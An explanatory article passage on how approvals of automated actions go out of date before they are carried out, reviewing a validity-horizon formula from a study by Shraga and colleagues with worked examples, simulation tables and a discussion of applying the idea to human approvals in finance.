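In an invented example, 60 of 100 actions are acceptable when checked. By the time the system would act, 12 of those 60 have become unacceptable and 10 of the other 40 have become acceptable, so the verdict has changed for 22 percent of the actions. But refusing an action that later becomes acceptable only misses an opportunity. If the system approves the 60 actions that were acceptable when checked, 12 of those approvals, or 20 percent, are out of date by the time it acts.

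Suppose a language model reviews the same 100 actions and approves 50 of the acceptable ones and, by mistake, 10 of the others. If 10 of the 50 correct approvals expire before use and 8 of the 10 mistakenly approved actions are still unacceptable at that time, 18 of the 60 approvals (30 percent) are invalid. Delay caused only 10 of those 18.

The figures for language models therefore mix bad judgments with outdated ones. They also come from four small or older models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so they are weak evidence about current reviewers.

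### The validity horizon

Shraga and colleagues call the estimated limit a validity horizon. For a measurement that must not exceed its limit, the horizon in control steps is

δ = min(δₘₐₓ, max(*m*, 0) / max(*v*, ε)), with *m* = θ − *z*.

Here θ is the limit, *z* is the current value, and *m* is the margin between them. The recent rate of change is *v*. The small constant ε prevents a measurement that happens to be still from getting an unlimited horizon, and δₘₐₓ caps every horizon. The system updates *v* at each step by giving the latest change a weight of one tenth:

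*v*ₜ = 0.1 × |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁| + 0.9 × *v*ₜ₋₁.

Suppose packet loss is 0.06 and the limit is 0.10, so the margin is 0.04. If packet loss has recently changed by 0.005 per step, the horizon is 0.04 / 0.005 = 8 steps. At 0.01 per step, it is 4 steps. If the reviewer takes eight steps to answer, the system uses the approval in the first case but rejects it in the second.

The approval may become outdated before the estimated eight steps have passed, because *v* is an average of past changes and future changes can be larger. If radio interference raises packet loss from 0.06 to 0.11 in the next step, the action is already unacceptable. The estimate would be reliable if no value changed by more than *v* in one step, because eight changes of at most 0.005 can't add up to more than the margin of 0.04.

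A fast, steady rise can also make the estimate wrong, because the average reacts slowly. Suppose packet loss starts to climb by 0.02 per step. After the first step it is 0.08 and the margin is 0.02, but *v* has risen only from 0.005 to 0.0065. The formula now allows three steps, but packet loss will pass the limit in two.

The horizon still did well in the simulations. The table gives the percentage of approvals that expired within eight steps, including for simpler versions that used only the margin or only the recent change.

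| System | No freshness check | Margin only | Recent change only | Validity horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0 | 0 | 23.9 | 0 |
| SimTune | 24.7 | 0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| mRUBiS | 13.8 | 0 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Switch | 6.8 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| SimDex | 3.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In these tests the fixed rule supplied the original approvals, so a reviewer's mistakes could not affect the results. Nobody tested the horizon on approvals from a language model.

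### What the fallback costs

The margin alone did better than the full formula in this table, but a system that refused everything would also score zero. When the horizon has passed, the system uses a fallback, a substitute for the proposed action, and the fallback may do the job worse. Shraga and colleagues measured this cost only in DeltaIoT, using the simulator's average reward, where a number closer to zero is better:

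| Method in DeltaIoT | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No freshness check | −960 |
| Validity horizon | −960 |
| Recent change only | −965 |
| Margin only | −1050 |
| Fixed deadline | −1200 |

Here the horizon removed all the expired approvals with no measured loss of performance, while the margin alone also removed them all but reduced performance somewhat. This is encouraging, but it comes from one system, one delay and one choice of fallback.

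The comparison puts fixed deadlines at a disadvantage because every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a deadline could only accept all of them or refuse all of them. The score of −1200 is probably the result of the system relying on the fallback throughout. Where delays vary, a deadline could accept the quick approvals and refuse the slow ones.

As Shraga and colleagues point out, doing nothing isn't automatically safe either. Holding a payment to Brandt Paper for an hour is harmless, but holding wages on payday isn't. A designer has to decide what happens after a refusal for each kind of action.

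### From control systems to people

*Approved Too Late* studies automated reviewers in control systems, with no human participants, so the rates it reports don't apply to human reviewers. But part of its argument applies to any reviewer whose answer takes time. A correct approval can become outdated without anyone making a mistake, and its age should be counted from the observation it was based on. A faster answer leaves less time for conditions to change but doesn't prevent them from changing.

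The formula carries over only in part, because it needs a measurement that has a meaningful limit and changes gradually enough for its past to be a guide. An account balance might qualify. The insurance claim has an amount and a limit, but it doesn't qualify because the amount can jump. If the estimate has stayed at $4,800 for a month, $200 below the limit, the recent change is close to zero and the formula gives the approval the longest life it can, even though the estimate then rises by $2,400 in one step. The formula also can't be applied to the example from Zhang and colleagues, in which a vendor is blocked after somebody has approved its invoice, because there is no quantity to measure.

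To decide how long a human approval should stay valid, a company would need to know how old the facts usually are when it acts and how often they change in that time. It could find out by taking last year's approvals and applying the same rules to the facts at the time of payment. This works for a rule such as a spending limit, but for a matter of judgment, someone would have to show the reviewer the updated case and ask again. People sometimes give different answers about identical facts, so the test should also include cases in which nothing has changed, to avoid mistaking ordinary inconsistency for expiry.

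Time limits may also affect how people review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that how well human approval works depends on workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking whether reviewers catch harmless test proposals that contain a material error. A company could place some of these test proposals just before an expiry to learn whether reviewers miss more errors when short of time.
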